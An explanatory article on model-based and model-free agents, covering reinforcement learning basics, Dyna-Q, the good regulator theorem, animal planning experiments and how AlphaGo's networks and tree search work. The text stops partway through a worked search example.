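# Model-based and model-free agents: what the terms mean, and whether training favours planners

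## What makes an agent model-based or model-free

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses an action. A model-based agent chooses by using a model of its environment to predict what its actions would lead to. A model-free agent acts on values or habits built up from past experience, without consulting such a model. The terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical rewards, and they correspond roughly to psychologists' distinction between goal-directed and habitual behaviour. A chess program is model-based if it works through the replies to each candidate move, and model-free if it looks up the position in an enormous table of stored moves. With a good enough table, the two programs would play identical games, and many disputes about the terms stem from that possibility.

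### States, rewards and values

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. At each step, the environment is in some state s and the agent takes an action a. The environment then returns a numerical reward r and moves to a next state s′. The transition model, written P(s′ | s, a), gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. The reward function R(s, a, s′) gives the reward for the step. "Markov" means that the transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

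A policy is a rule that maps what the agent has observed to an action, or to probabilities over actions. The agent's task is to find a policy with a high expected return, where the return is the sum of all future rewards. Most formulations multiply each reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts as 8.1. Setting γ to 1 removes the discounting.

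A value function estimates this total, either from a state, V(s), or from an action taken in a state, Q(s, a). Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook of the field, build most of their methods on one property of such values, namely that the value of a state depends on the values of the states that can follow it. When V stands for the value under the best possible policy, the dependence takes the form of the Bellman optimality equation:

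V(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ]

The value of state s is the value of the best action available there. An action's value is an average over the states it might lead to, weighted by their probabilities. Each of those states contributes the reward for the transition plus its own discounted value.

Each state has one such equation, so a problem with n states gives n equations in n unknowns, which anyone who knows P and R can in principle solve. In practice this is rarely possible. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ states, and Sutton and Barto estimated that an exact solution would take thousands of years on the fastest computers of their day. Practical agents therefore have to approximate the solution, which they can do with or without P.

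### Learning from what happened, and looking ahead

Q-learning does without. It keeps a table with one estimate Q(s, a) for every pair of state and action, and after each real step it changes a single entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r and s′ are the reward and the state that actually followed. The first two terms in the bracket are a new estimate of the action's value, and the whole bracket is the difference between the new estimate and the old one. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that difference the update closes. The update doesn't use the transition model. Over many visits, more likely next states turn up more often, so the running average in the table takes the place of the sum over s′ in the Bellman equation. The agent usually takes the action with the largest entry for its current state, but occasionally takes a random one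 to keep exploring.

One-step lookahead evaluates the right-hand side of the Bellman equation at the moment of choice:

chosen action = argmaxₐ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ]

("Argmax" picks the action that gives the largest result.) This procedure requires P and R. It assigns values to states, so the agent must first predict which states its actions would lead to. A deeper search repeats the calculation from each predicted state.

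Sutton and Barto point out that an agent with exactly correct state values needs only one step of lookahead to behave optimally. An agent with exactly correct action values needs no lookahead, because its table of values "effectively caches the results of all one-step-ahead searches". It can therefore behave optimally with no model of the environment's dynamics. If planning has an advantage, it must come from situations where the stored values are poor, from changes in the environment, or from the amount of experience needed to learn good values.

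The transition model may be given, as the rules of chess are, or learned. The simplest way to learn one is by counting. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020), estimates the probability that action a in state s leads to s′ by dividing the number of times it did so by the number of times the agent took a in s. If nine of ten tries led to s′, the estimate is 0.9. In environments with many states, the table of counts becomes too large, so researchers fit a neural network instead. For many purposes, a planner needs only a program that produces one plausible next state at a time, not the full list of probabilities. Such a program can be easier to write, just as simulating a throw of twelve dice is easier than working out the odds of every total.

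Moerland and colleagues define a model more abstractly, as reversible access to the dynamics of the environment. An agent with a model can return to the same state repeatedly and try a different action each time, while an agent without one has to continue from the state its last action led to, as people do in ordinary life. This definition is useful because it covers both a rulebook and a trained network.

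### Three things the label can describe

Writers apply "model-based" and "model-free" to the algorithm that trains an agent, to the procedure the agent runs when it acts, and to the knowledge a network holds after training. Often the same label fits all three. Q-learning with a table is model-free in every sense. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, is model-based in every sense because it learns a model and chooses moves in that model by Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), a planning method that grows a tree of simulated moves and plays the move it visited most. But an agent can be model-based in one sense and model-free in another, so an argument from one sense to another needs a further premise.

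Dyna-Q, a simple agent in Sutton and Barto's textbook, is model-based in training but model-free in acting. After each real step, it makes the ordinary Q-learning update and records the resulting reward and next state in a table. It then picks n state-action pairs at random from those it has already tried, looks up their recorded outcomes, and applies the Q-learning update to each as though the step had just happened again. When it acts, it simulates nothing and chooses the action with the largest stored value, exactly as a Q-learner does.

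The simulated steps make learning much faster. In a maze of 47 states, Sutton and Barto's agent with n = 0, which is plain Q-learning, took about 25 episodes to reach near-optimal performance. It took about five episodes with five simulated steps for each real one, and three with fifty. Simulation reduces the real experience the agent needs, but the final policy is much the same. AlphaGo, the Go program that beat human champions, had the opposite mismatch. It searched ahead at every move, but it judged positions partly with a value network trained on self-play games of a policy network that had been refined by model-free reinforcement learning.

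A network may be trained without a model and still acquire predictive knowledge that nobody designed into it. The best-known candidate is a recurrent network called the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). Its developers trained it without any model, but according to *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), it forms plans internally.

An agent can also learn a model without using it to choose actions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes systems that learn to predict actions and future observations together. The joint probability of an action and the observation after it splits into two factors, a policy (the probability of the action given the history) and a model (the probability of the observation given the history and the action), and one network can learn both. If a developer then deploys only the policy, the network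 has learned what actions lead to but need not use that knowledge when choosing them. Conversely, AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, plans at every move without having learned a transition model, because its search uses the given rules of the game.

The word "planning" is also ambiguous. Sutton and Barto use it for any computation that takes a model as input and produces or improves a policy, so the background updates in Dyna-Q count as planning. Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, reserve it for using a simulator or world model to inform upcoming actions. It is safer to specify which meaning is intended. Planning during training uses simulated experience to improve stored values or a stored policy. Decision-time planning chooses the present action by forming possible action sequences and evaluating their predicted consequences.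 A policy that maps observation to action without decision-time planning is reactive, however much simulation was used to train it.

Even model-free training is less distinct from model-based training than it looks. Many agents that everyone classes as model-free keep a buffer of past transitions and train on them repeatedly. Moerland and colleagues remark that such a buffer amounts to a crude transition model, stored as raw data. The table in Dyna-Q is hardly more than that, since it only returns outcomes the agent has already seen. Neither can predict the result of an action the agent has not yet tried, and most claims about planning concern models that can.

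### Models, hidden models and records of the present

The term "world model" is now used loosely. Zhu, who tries to clarify it, defines it broadly to include any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics. For questions about planning, it is more useful to define a world model narrowly, as a learned or given approximation of the transition model that can predict the results of actions. A network that predicts the next video frame from earlier frames, without taking actions as input, does not meet this narrower definition. Zhu points out that such a network averages over whatever the people or robots in its training data did, which limits its use for choosing between actions.

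A record of the present state does not make an agent model-based either. An agent that sees only part of its surroundings needs an internal summary of its history to act well, and a trained network may have an excellent one. But a summary of the present state doesn't predict what would happen next. An agent at a fork, for example, may have an accurate record of its own position and no information about where the left-hand path leads. Zhu draws the same distinction formally, with an encoder that maps the history to an internal representation and a separate dynamics model that predicts how that representation changes when the agent acts.

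World models can also be explicit or implicit. An explicit model is a separate component that the designers built in, like the one in MuZero. An implicit model is predictive knowledge of the environment encoded in a network that was given no such component. (Moerland and colleagues use "implicit" more broadly, for any method that makes model learning or planning part of a single end-to-end optimisation.) Engineers can find an explicit model in the code and query it, but they have to infer an implicit one from the network's behaviour or internal activity, and that inference can fail.

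An experiment by Chung and colleagues shows how much harder the inference is. They trained four agents on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so one careless push may make a level unsolvable. The explicit planners were MuZero and Thinker, an agent that learns how to use a built-in world model. DRC represented implicit planning, and IMPALA, a standard model-free agent, represented no planning. A separate network then tried to predict each agent's next five actions, and a prediction counted only if all five were right. For MuZero, the predictor was right 40% of the time when given only the current state and action, and 87% of the time when also given the simulated line of play that MuZero's search had visited most.

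Access to the hidden activity improved predictions only moderately for both DRC and IMPALA. Chung and colleagues suggest that the activity may contain plans, or may simply be a cleaner description of the current state, which the predictor can learn from more easily than the raw image. Their experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Because predictability also rose for IMPALA, which was chosen for its lack of planning, such a rise is weak evidence that a network plans.

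### Two rooms

In a simple example, an agent can go left to room A, where it collects a reward of 10, or right to room B, where it collects 5. The trip ends when it enters a room, and there is no discounting. After enough trips, a Q-learner has stored a value of 10 for left and 5 for right. A planner has recorded which room each direction leads to and the reward in each room. Both go left every time, so an observer couldn't tell them apart.

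Now the reward in room A falls to 2. Each agent finds this out by being placed directly in A, without walking there from the start. The planner corrects its entry for A, and at its next choice it compares 2 with 5 and goes right. The Q-learner has no entry for room A, and its entry for going left from the start is unchanged because it has not gone left since the reward fell. It goes left, collects 2 and, with a learning rate of 0.5, revises the value of left to 10 + 0.5 × (2 − 10) = 6. That is still more than 5, so it goes left again, and the value falls to 6 + 0.5 × (2 − 6) = 4. This is less than 5, so it goes right at the next choice.

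| Moment | Q-learner: left, right | Q-learner's next choice | Planner: left, right | Planner's next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 10, 5 | left | 10, 5 | left |
| After placement in room A | 10, 5 | left | 2, 5 | right |
| After one more trip to A | 6, 5 | left | 2, 5 | right |
| After two more trips to A | 4, 5 | right | 2, 5 | right |

A higher learning rate shortens the delay but cannot remove it. The Q-learner needs ten more trips at a rate of 0.1 and one at a rate of 1. Sutton and Barto make the same point with a hypothetical rat in a maze with four goal boxes. The rat is placed in the best box and finds that the reward there has dropped from 4 to 1. If it has a model, it can head for the box worth 3 on its next run, with no further experience of the maze.

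An agent that plans only in the background falls in between. Suppose it keeps the same records as the planner and rehearses trips from the start before it next has to choose. Its stored value for left falls to 6 and then to 4, just as the Q-learner's does, but the two trips are simulated rather than real. This works only if what the agent observes updates the part of the model that its planning uses. The textbook version of Dyna-Q stores each reward under the state and action that preceded it, here "start, left", so being placed in room A would not change its table, and all its rehearsals would go on returning 10.

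An outdated model can also keep an agent from finding a better route. In another of Sutton and Barto's mazes, a shorter path to the goal opened after 3,000 steps, but the ordinary Dyna-Q agent never took it. Its model didn't include the new path, and the more the agent planned, the less likely it was to find the opening by exploring. Planning helps an agent adjust quickly when its model is right about the things that matter. Whether agents can learn such models in complicated environments is an empirical question.

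### Do planners do better, and does training make them?

People who believe the future belongs to agents that model the world and plan are usually making two claims. The first is that an agent given a world model and a search procedure will earn more reward than a model-free agent on the same task, or the same reward from less experience. Researchers can test this by running both kinds of agent and comparing results. The second is that training produces planners even where none was built in, so that a network that starts as a bare mapping from observations to actions ends up predicting consequences and using them to choose actions. Scores can't settle the second claim, because a network that had learned enough good habits could score just as well without planning. Settling it requires either examining the inside of the network or proving that only a planner could perform so well.

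The claims are logically independent. Explicit planners might always outperform other agents even if ordinary training never produces planning, perhaps because the network has too few steps of computation to carry out a search. Or training might regularly produce internal planners, which might be why a separate planning component adds so little.

Both claims also say that planning is favoured, and at least three different things may favour it. The first is natural selection, which works on animals over generations through survival and reproduction. Sutton and Barto think it likely that goal-directed control was a major advance in the evolution of animal intelligence. The second is developers, who decide which designs to build and which to drop, weighing cost and convenience along with performance. In the preface to the same book, Sutton and Barto attribute their choice of topics to a long-standing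 interest in inexpensive model-free methods that should scale to large applications, a choice that favours model-free methods over planning. The third is the optimiser, the procedure that sets a network's weights by making many small changes, each slightly improving the score on the training data.

Evolution, developers and optimisers work under different constraints. Planning takes an animal time and brain tissue, and every move that a developer's program simulates takes computing time. An optimiser works on a network whose size someone else has already fixed. Using the whole network takes no extra computation, but the optimiser can reach a planner only through small changes that each raise the score. A finding that evolution favoured planning in mammals, or that a laboratory was right to add search to a game-playing program, is therefore weak evidence about what an optimiser will do to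 a network that has neither a model nor a search procedure built in.

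## Internal models in animals, regulators and robots, 1948 to 2020

Long before anyone trained an artificial agent, psychologists were arguing about whether animals plan. According to the dominant theory of the 1940s, a rat learns a maze as a chain of responses. On this account, each time the rat reaches food, the reward strengthens the link between the sight of a junction and the turn it made there. In "Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men" (1948), Edward Tolman of the University of California, Berkeley, argued that rats also learn the maze's layout and use it once they have a reason to.

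Tolman's best evidence came from latent learning. In 1930 he and Charles Honzik ran three groups of hungry rats through a maze with fourteen junctions, once a day. One group found food at the end every day, another never did, and the third found it only from the eleventh day. The third group made many errors for the first ten days. Almost as soon as these rats had found food, they made about as few errors as the rats that had found it every day. Food could not have strengthened the right turns during the first ten days, because there was none. A plain Q-learner would have stored only zeros during that time, and once the food appeared, it would have carried the food's value back towards the entrance by about one junction per trip.

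Tolman's other famous experiment, the sunburst maze, is weaker evidence for cognitive maps. He and two colleagues trained rats to reach food by a roundabout path, then blocked that path and opened eighteen others that fanned out from the same table. Just over a third of the rats took the one that pointed closest to where the food had been. But a lamp stood near the food, and a rat could have walked towards the light without any map. *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps*, a review of later sunburst studies, describes a much messier record than textbooks do, and cites researchers who would drop the idea of cognitive maps altogether. What Tolman meant by a map is also disputed. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that he was continuing a quarrel among behaviourists, and that later readers distorted Tolman's paper by treating it as a break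 with behaviourism.

### Goals and habits in the rat

Outcome devaluation is a sharper test of whether an animal acts on the outcome it expects. In experiments that Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published in 1981, rats learned to press a lever for food pellets. Then, away from the lever, the experimenters fed them the pellets and injected them with a drug that made them ill, until they refused to eat the pellets. Finally, the rats could press the lever again, but it no longer delivered anything.

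Because no pellets arrived, the rats could not learn by experience that pressing now led to something unpleasant. A rat that pressed less had to be combining two pieces of knowledge, that the lever produces pellets and that pellets are now bad. A rat that relied on a stored value for pressing would carry on as before, like the Q-learner that keeps walking to room A after the reward there has dropped.

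The rats did press less, but only after limited training. Adams reported in 1982 that rats trained with 100 rewarded presses cut back after devaluation, while rats trained with 500 kept pressing at much the same rate. Rats can therefore press the same lever for a goal or out of habit, and practice moves them towards habit. However, a rat can pass this test with a very simple model, containing only the single transition from press to pellet, and may be unable to look two steps ahead.

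### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, set out to prove that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. They concluded that a brain must learn by forming models of its environment. Ashby was a founder of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. Engineers and neuroscientists have cited the paper's title as an established result ever since.

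Their setting has three ingredients. Events s occur in the system with fixed probabilities p(s). The regulator responds to each event with an action r, possibly at random, according to probabilities p(r | s). Event and action together determine an outcome z. Conant and Ashby count regulation as successful when the outcomes have the lowest possible entropy,

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

which measures how widely the outcomes spread. It is zero if the same outcome always occurs. Entropy measures constancy, so a regulator that produced the same disaster every time would score perfectly.

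According to the theorem, the simplest of the regulators that minimise the entropy of outcomes takes a single action for each event. The proof is by contradiction. If an optimal regulator sometimes brought about outcome z₁ and sometimes z₂ after the same event s, it could lower the entropy by shifting a little probability towards whichever outcome is more common overall. For example, if z₁ makes up 70% of all outcomes and z₂ 30%, moving ten percentage points from z₂ to z₁ lowers the entropy from 0.88 bits to 0.72. The regulator was therefore not optimal. So every action that an optimal regulator uses after s must lead to the same outcome, and it can keep one of those actions and drop the rest without changing the outcome. The result is a function from events to actions, which Conant and Ashby call a model of the system. They accept that some optimal regulators are not models, and describe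 these as "unnecessarily complex".

In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, they proved that some best policy is deterministic. The proof doesn't require the regulator to predict anything. Suppose the weather outside a room is either stormy or calm, and the regulator can open or shut a window. If shutting it always leaves the air still, "always shut" gives an entropy of zero and assigns exactly one action to each kind of weather. By the paper's definition, this regulator is a model of the weather, though it would behave the same way in any climate. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) object in *General agents contain world models* that the supposed model could be a constant function like this one. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, gives the example of a regulator that outputs a copy of the system's state. He adds that the regulator in the proof sees the state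 perfectly, so it has nothing to reconstruct.

Wentworth then looks for conditions under which a regulator really would need a model. In his version, information arrives in two batches. After the first, the regulator must decide what to remember, and only the second reveals which of many problems it has to solve. A courier who always delivers to one address can remember a list of turns. One who studies the city before learning the address has to remember the streets. Wentworth proves that the memory must match the probability distribution over states of the system, given the first batch, if four things hold:

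- the regulator decides optimally;
- information arrives in stages and must wait in memory;
- memory is costly, so the regulator stores as little as it can;
- the possible problems are varied enough that any two different beliefs about the system would call for different actions in at least one of them.

The variety of problems does most of the work here, and success at one fixed task would not be enough. But the result is still some way from a world model in the narrow sense. If "the system" means only its present state, the memory is merely a record of the present. The transition model comes in only if the way the environment responds to actions is itself among the things the regulator is unsure about. (Richens and colleagues have since proved a result about transition models themselves, for agents that can pursue many goals.)

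Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) propose another replacement in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*. They note that artificial life researchers have built many systems that perform their tasks with no apparent model, and prove that an observer can still interpret any successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment. On that reading, whether an agent has a model depends partly on how someone chooses to describe it, so having a model in this sense is a poor guide to the agent's internal mechanism.

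### Brooks's robots and Sutton's Dyna

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, came to the opposite conclusion from Conant and Ashby by building machines. Robots of the 1970s and 1980s typically built a detailed internal description of a room, planned a route through it, and moved, often very slowly. In "Intelligence without representation" (1991), Brooks proposed doing without the description, arguing that a robot can use its sensors to consult the world itself, which is always up to date.

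He built his robots in layers that each linked sensing directly to action. The lowest layer of one early robot steered it away from obstacles. A layer above made it wander, and another made it head for distant places it detected by sonar. Herbert, a later robot from his laboratory, collected drink cans from offices. It stopped when it had lined itself up with a can, and its arm reached out because the arm's controller detected that the wheels had stopped. Each part reacted to a situation that another part had produced in the world, with no central plan connecting them.

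These robots count against the title of Conant and Ashby's paper but not against its theorem, because its definition of a model includes a reflex that assigns one action to each situation. Brooks's position was also milder than its reputation. In a later reply to critics, reproduced in a historical review that shares his paper's title, *Intelligence without Representation*, he allowed for "representations which are partial models of the world". He rejected the complete, object-by-object description that conventional AI required.

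His approach works best where mistakes are easy to undo. A robot that turns the wrong way can sense its new position and turn back. In Sokoban, a box pushed into a corner is stuck there. Sensing alone won't keep a player from making that push; the player also needs a way to predict its result or a stored habit of avoiding it.

In the same years Sutton, later the co-author of the textbook, was working on Dyna, an agent that reacts as quickly as Brooks's robots but learns with the help of a model. *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* describes the results. Dyna, of which Dyna-Q is one version, uses its model only to rehearse imagined steps between real ones, so "no planning intervenes between perception and action", as Sutton put it in *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting* (1991).

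One of his mazes, a grid of six squares by nine with a reward only at the goal, shows why rehearsal makes learning faster. Halfway through its second trip, an agent without imagined steps had learned only one useful move, the last one before the goal, because each trip extended its knowledge backwards by a single step. Tolman's late-fed rats seem to have avoided this slow, trip-by-trip learning. Halfway through its own second trip, an agent that took 100 imagined steps for every real one had a policy that covered much of the maze, and it generally followed the best route by its fourth trip.

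Sutton also changed the maze during learning. After 1,000 steps he closed the short route and opened a longer one. An early version of Dyna earned almost nothing for the next 2,000 steps, while Dyna-Q found the detour after about 800. To help an agent notice improvements as well as obstacles, he gave one version a bonus of ε√n for trying an action, where n is the number of steps since the agent last tried it in reality and ε is a small constant. Because the bonus also applied to imagined updates, the agent could learn to travel to distant places where its model relied on old experience. When a shortcut opened, the agent with the bonus found it, while ordinary Dyna-Q never took it. The extra exploration slightly lowered the agent's rewards while the maze stayed the same.

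Sutton (1991), in *Planning by Incremental Dynamic Programming*, claimed that this background planning would eventually make the stored responses optimal, however deep a search the task required. He acknowledged that in tasks too large for a table, the result would depend on how well the agent's learning method generalised. Dyna complicates the question of what selection favours, because a designer has good reason to include the model, yet the resulting agent always acts from stored responses.

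### Two controllers in one brain

If the rat has both goals and habits, its brain needs a way to select which of them controls a given lever press. Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed a rule for this in 2005. In their account, the prefrontal cortex plans by searching a tree of future states, while the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain that other experiments had linked to habit, stores learned values. Each system estimates the value of every available action and how uncertain that estimate is. The system with the less uncertain estimate for an action controls that action.

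The two kinds of uncertainty change differently with experience. The planner uses data efficiently, because one observation of where an action leads can improve every plan that passes through it. But searching a tree is laborious and error-prone, and Daw, Niv and Dayan assumed that it adds some noise that practice cannot remove. The stored values start out very unreliable, because each builds on other unreliable estimates, but they keep improving.

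In an invented example, the planner's uncertainty after n trials is 1/n + 0.1 and that of the stored values is 4/n. After 10 trials the planner is less uncertain, at 0.2 against 0.4. The two are equal at 30 trials, and by 100 the stored values are less uncertain, at 0.04 against 0.11. Control therefore passes from planning to habit, as it did in Adams's rats. The account also fits the finding that heavily trained rats may press the lever out of habit while still adjusting how often they go to the food tray, because going to the tray is so close to the food that the planner has little searching to do.

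On this theory, planning is mainly useful early in learning and after conditions change. Once a brain has practised a stable task for long enough, it does better to stop planning, so natural selection could favour the ability to plan without favouring its constant use.

### The two-step task

Devaluation gives only one informative test per animal, because the food can lose its value only once. In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (2011), Daw, Gershman and colleagues designed a game that separates the two systems on every trial. Hundreds of later experiments have used this game, known as the two-step task.

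In the version that *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* describes, the player first chooses left or right. Left usually leads to a green screen and right to a yellow one. On either screen, the player then chooses between two options, each of which may pay out. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* gives the probabilities. Each first choice leads to its usual screen 70% of the time and to the other screen 30% of the time. The chances of a payout drift slowly and independently between 25% and 75%, so the player has to keep learning.

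The telling trials are those with a rare transition. Suppose a player believes that both screens are worth 0.5, chooses left, lands unexpectedly on yellow and wins. A model-free learner credits the choice that came before the reward, so it becomes more likely to go left again. A planner raises its estimate of the yellow screen instead, say to 0.6, and works out the value of each first choice:

left = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53

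right = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57

The planner therefore switches to right, which usually leads to yellow. If the player had won nothing, it would have lowered its estimate for yellow and stayed with left.

| Previous trial | Model-free learner tends to | Planner tends to |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | repeat its first choice | repeat its first choice |
| Rare transition, reward | repeat | switch |
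| Common transition, no reward | switch | switch |
| Rare transition, no reward | switch | repeat |

People's choices showed both model-free learning and planning. A reward made them more likely to repeat their first choice whatever the transition had been, as it would for a model-free learner, but the size of the effect depended on whether the transition was common or rare, as it would for a planner. Daw and colleagues also scanned the players' brains and found that activity in the ventral striatum reflected both kinds of prediction, in proportions that matched each one's influence on the players' choices. They had expected the activity to follow only the model-free prediction errors, meaning the gaps between the reward a model-free learner would expect and the reward it got. The finding is hard to reconcile with two separate systems that take turns.

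Researchers have reproduced this mixture many times. *Deliberation and Procedural Automation on a Two-Step Task for Rats* lists many human studies in which a hybrid of the two algorithms explained choices better than either alone. In *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions*, a 2025 study of alcohol use disorder, the average weight on planning was 0.63, on a scale from 0 (purely model-free) to 1 (purely model-based).

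*When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* uses simulations to show that model-based players of the original game earn no more than model-free ones. A quick calculation suggests why there is so little to gain. Suppose the best option on one screen is rewarded 60% of the time and the best on the other 50%. The right first choice raises the chance of reaching the better screen from 0.3 to 0.7, which gains (0.7 − 0.3) × 0.1 = 0.04 of a reward per trial. A few hundred trials of this game could not have taught people to plan, so they evidently arrive at the laboratory already inclined to do it.

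### Habits that look like plans

The table of predictions also assumes a particularly simple model-free learner, which uses only its own choice and the reward from the previous trial. In *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) showed by simulation that other model-free strategies can produce behaviour that looks like planning.

A player can learn by trial and error that left tends to win after a win on green, that right tends to win after a win on yellow, and that the reverse holds after a loss. This is a habit triggered by the place and result of the last trial. The player stores no information about where left and right lead, and simulates nothing. Yet it makes the same choice as the planner in all four cases, including switching to right after a rare transition and a win on yellow. Akam and colleagues also found that seemingly harmless changes to the task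 could make the standard analysis misleading even for simpler learners.

One remedy is to change the transitions. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a version in which the usual destinations of the two first choices occasionally swap. A planner that notices the swap updates its model and continues planning. After the swap, the habit of going right after a win on yellow usually leads to the wrong screen, and over the whole experiment, where the last reward was found no longer predicts the best first choice. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* describes experiments in which the player is also told when a swap has happened.

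This rules out one family of habits, but a learner with enough memory could acquire a more elaborate habit that also tracks recent transitions. The same difficulty arose again when researchers gave the two-step task to recurrent networks. Conversely, a planner that chooses whole sequences of actions, and repeats a sequence that has just been rewarded, would look partly model-free. Latent learning and devaluation in other animals also support the claim that people plan, but a planner's pattern of choices on the original two-step task is weak evidence of planning.

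### Where planning would pay

None of these experiments explains why evolution would have produced planners. To study this question, Mugan and MacIver simulated encounters between predators and prey in *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators* (2020). A prey animal on a grid tried to reach safety before a predator caught it, and could simulate possible futures before moving. Mugan and MacIver varied how much the prey planned, how far it could see and how much cover the habitat offered.

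Planning gave the prey a significant advantage only under conditions like those on land. Water absorbs and scatters light, so an aquatic animal usually detects a predator only when it is already close, and a fast stock response then works as well as any other. Animals can see much further through air. MacIver and colleagues estimated in 2017 that the larger eyes of the first land vertebrates, combined with vision through air, increased the volume of space they could monitor about a millionfold.

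Planning gave the greatest advantage in habitats that mixed open ground with clumps of cover, such as savannas, rather than in those where animals could see farthest. On open ground, predator and prey can always see each other, so one escape route is about as good as another. In dense vegetation, neither can see far enough to plan ahead. In a patchy habitat, the prey can spot the predator at a distance and then break its line of sight, so the value of a route depends on what each animal will be able to see several moves later.

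The simulations show in which habitats planning would benefit an animal already able to plan. They cannot show that selection in those habitats produced this ability, or that each small step towards it would have improved survival. In 2024 Lai, MacIver and colleagues described a similar situation for live animals, an arena in which mice cross a lattice of movable obstacles while a robot threatens them with puffs of air. The mice varied their routes and peeked around obstacles, as planners might, but a well-practised habit of peeking would look the same.

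Richens and colleagues doubt that world models needed a special setting to evolve. They argue that an animal would already need one if it faced a variety of simple navigation problems and could die by failing at the first attempt. Unpredictable food supplies and complicated social lives, which other theorists have proposed as pressures, would not be required. The same reasoning would apply to patchy habitats. But Richens and colleagues are explaining why an animal would come to know what its actions lead to, whereas Mugan and MacIver are asking when it benefits from stopping to simulate the alternatives before moving. An animal could have that knowledge in its habits without ever simulating alternatives.

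## AlphaGo, a planner with a model-free policy network, 2016 to 2024

Researchers can switch off a game-playing program's simulation of alternatives, which they can't do with an animal, and measure how well the program plays from habit alone. The best-known such program is DeepMind's AlphaGo. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. A position offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can search every line to the end. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, five games to none, becoming the first program to beat a professional at full-sized Go without a handicap. In March 2016 a later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, four games to one.

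### How AlphaGo learned

Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, describe the version of AlphaGo that played Fan Hui. They first trained a policy network to predict the human player's move in about 30 million positions from games between people on an internet server. A slow version, which averaged the network's answers over eight rotations and reflections of the board, was right 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier work. The smaller, faster network that AlphaGo used in matches scored 55.4%.

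They then made a copy of this network and improved the copy by reinforcement learning. For one day it played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, in 10,000 batches of 128 games. After each batch, the training program changed the weights ρ for every move a that the network had made in a position s:

Δρ ∝ z · ∂ log p(a | s) / ∂ρ

Here p(a | s) is the probability the network gave to the move, and z is +1 if the network won the game and −1 if it lost. This method, called policy gradient, makes every move from a won game more likely and every move from a lost game less likely. Many good moves count as bad because they occurred in lost games, but good moves occur more often in wins, so the errors tend to cancel out over a million games.

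The update is model-free because it uses only the moves the network played and the final result. A computer applied the rules of Go to run each game, but the game was the environment, as the maze was for the Q-learner. Training never went back to a position to try a different move, so it used no model in Moerland and colleagues' sense.

Planning still contributed to this network indirectly. Its initial weights came from training it to imitate people, who plan. Its input also included the results of some hand-programmed lookahead, such as whether a move would succeed in a "ladder", a forced capturing sequence that can run across the board.

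The refined network, playing without search, won more than 80% of its games against the network trained only on human moves. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program of the time, which ran 100,000 simulations before every move. The best earlier network without search had won 11% of its games against Pachi. A reactive policy had therefore beaten a planner, although Pachi had no deep network to guide its simulations and was only about as strong as a good amateur.

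Finally, Silver and colleagues trained a value network to predict the winner from a position if the refined policy played both sides. They first trained it on complete human games, but it memorised the results because successive positions differ by a single stone and share an outcome. They solved this by generating 30 million self-play games and training on one position from each. The finished network was almost as accurate as playing a position out many times with the refined policy, and used 15,000 times less computation.

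### How the search chooses a move

During matches, AlphaGo combined these networks in a Monte Carlo tree search, using the rules of Go as an exact model that it did not have to learn. This search makes the whole system a planner, even though model-free training produced one of its networks.

Each simulation starts from the current position and follows moves down the tree. At every position on the way, it takes the move with the highest total of two terms:

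chosen move = argmaxₐ [ Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)) ]

Q(s, a) is the average result of the simulations that have tried the move. The second term is a bonus for exploration. P(s, a) is the prior probability that the policy network gives to the move. N(s, a) is the number of visits to that move, N(s) is the number of visits to all moves from the position, and c is a constant. The bonus is large for moves with a high prior, and it shrinks as the search visits them.

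Suppose the search has made 12 visits from some position and c is 1. Move A has an average of 0.50, a prior of 0.6 and 10 visits. Move B has an average of 0.55, a prior of 0.3 and 2 visits. Their scores are

A: 0.50 + 0.6 × √12 / 11 = 0.69

B: 0.55 + 0.3 × √12 / 3 = 0.90

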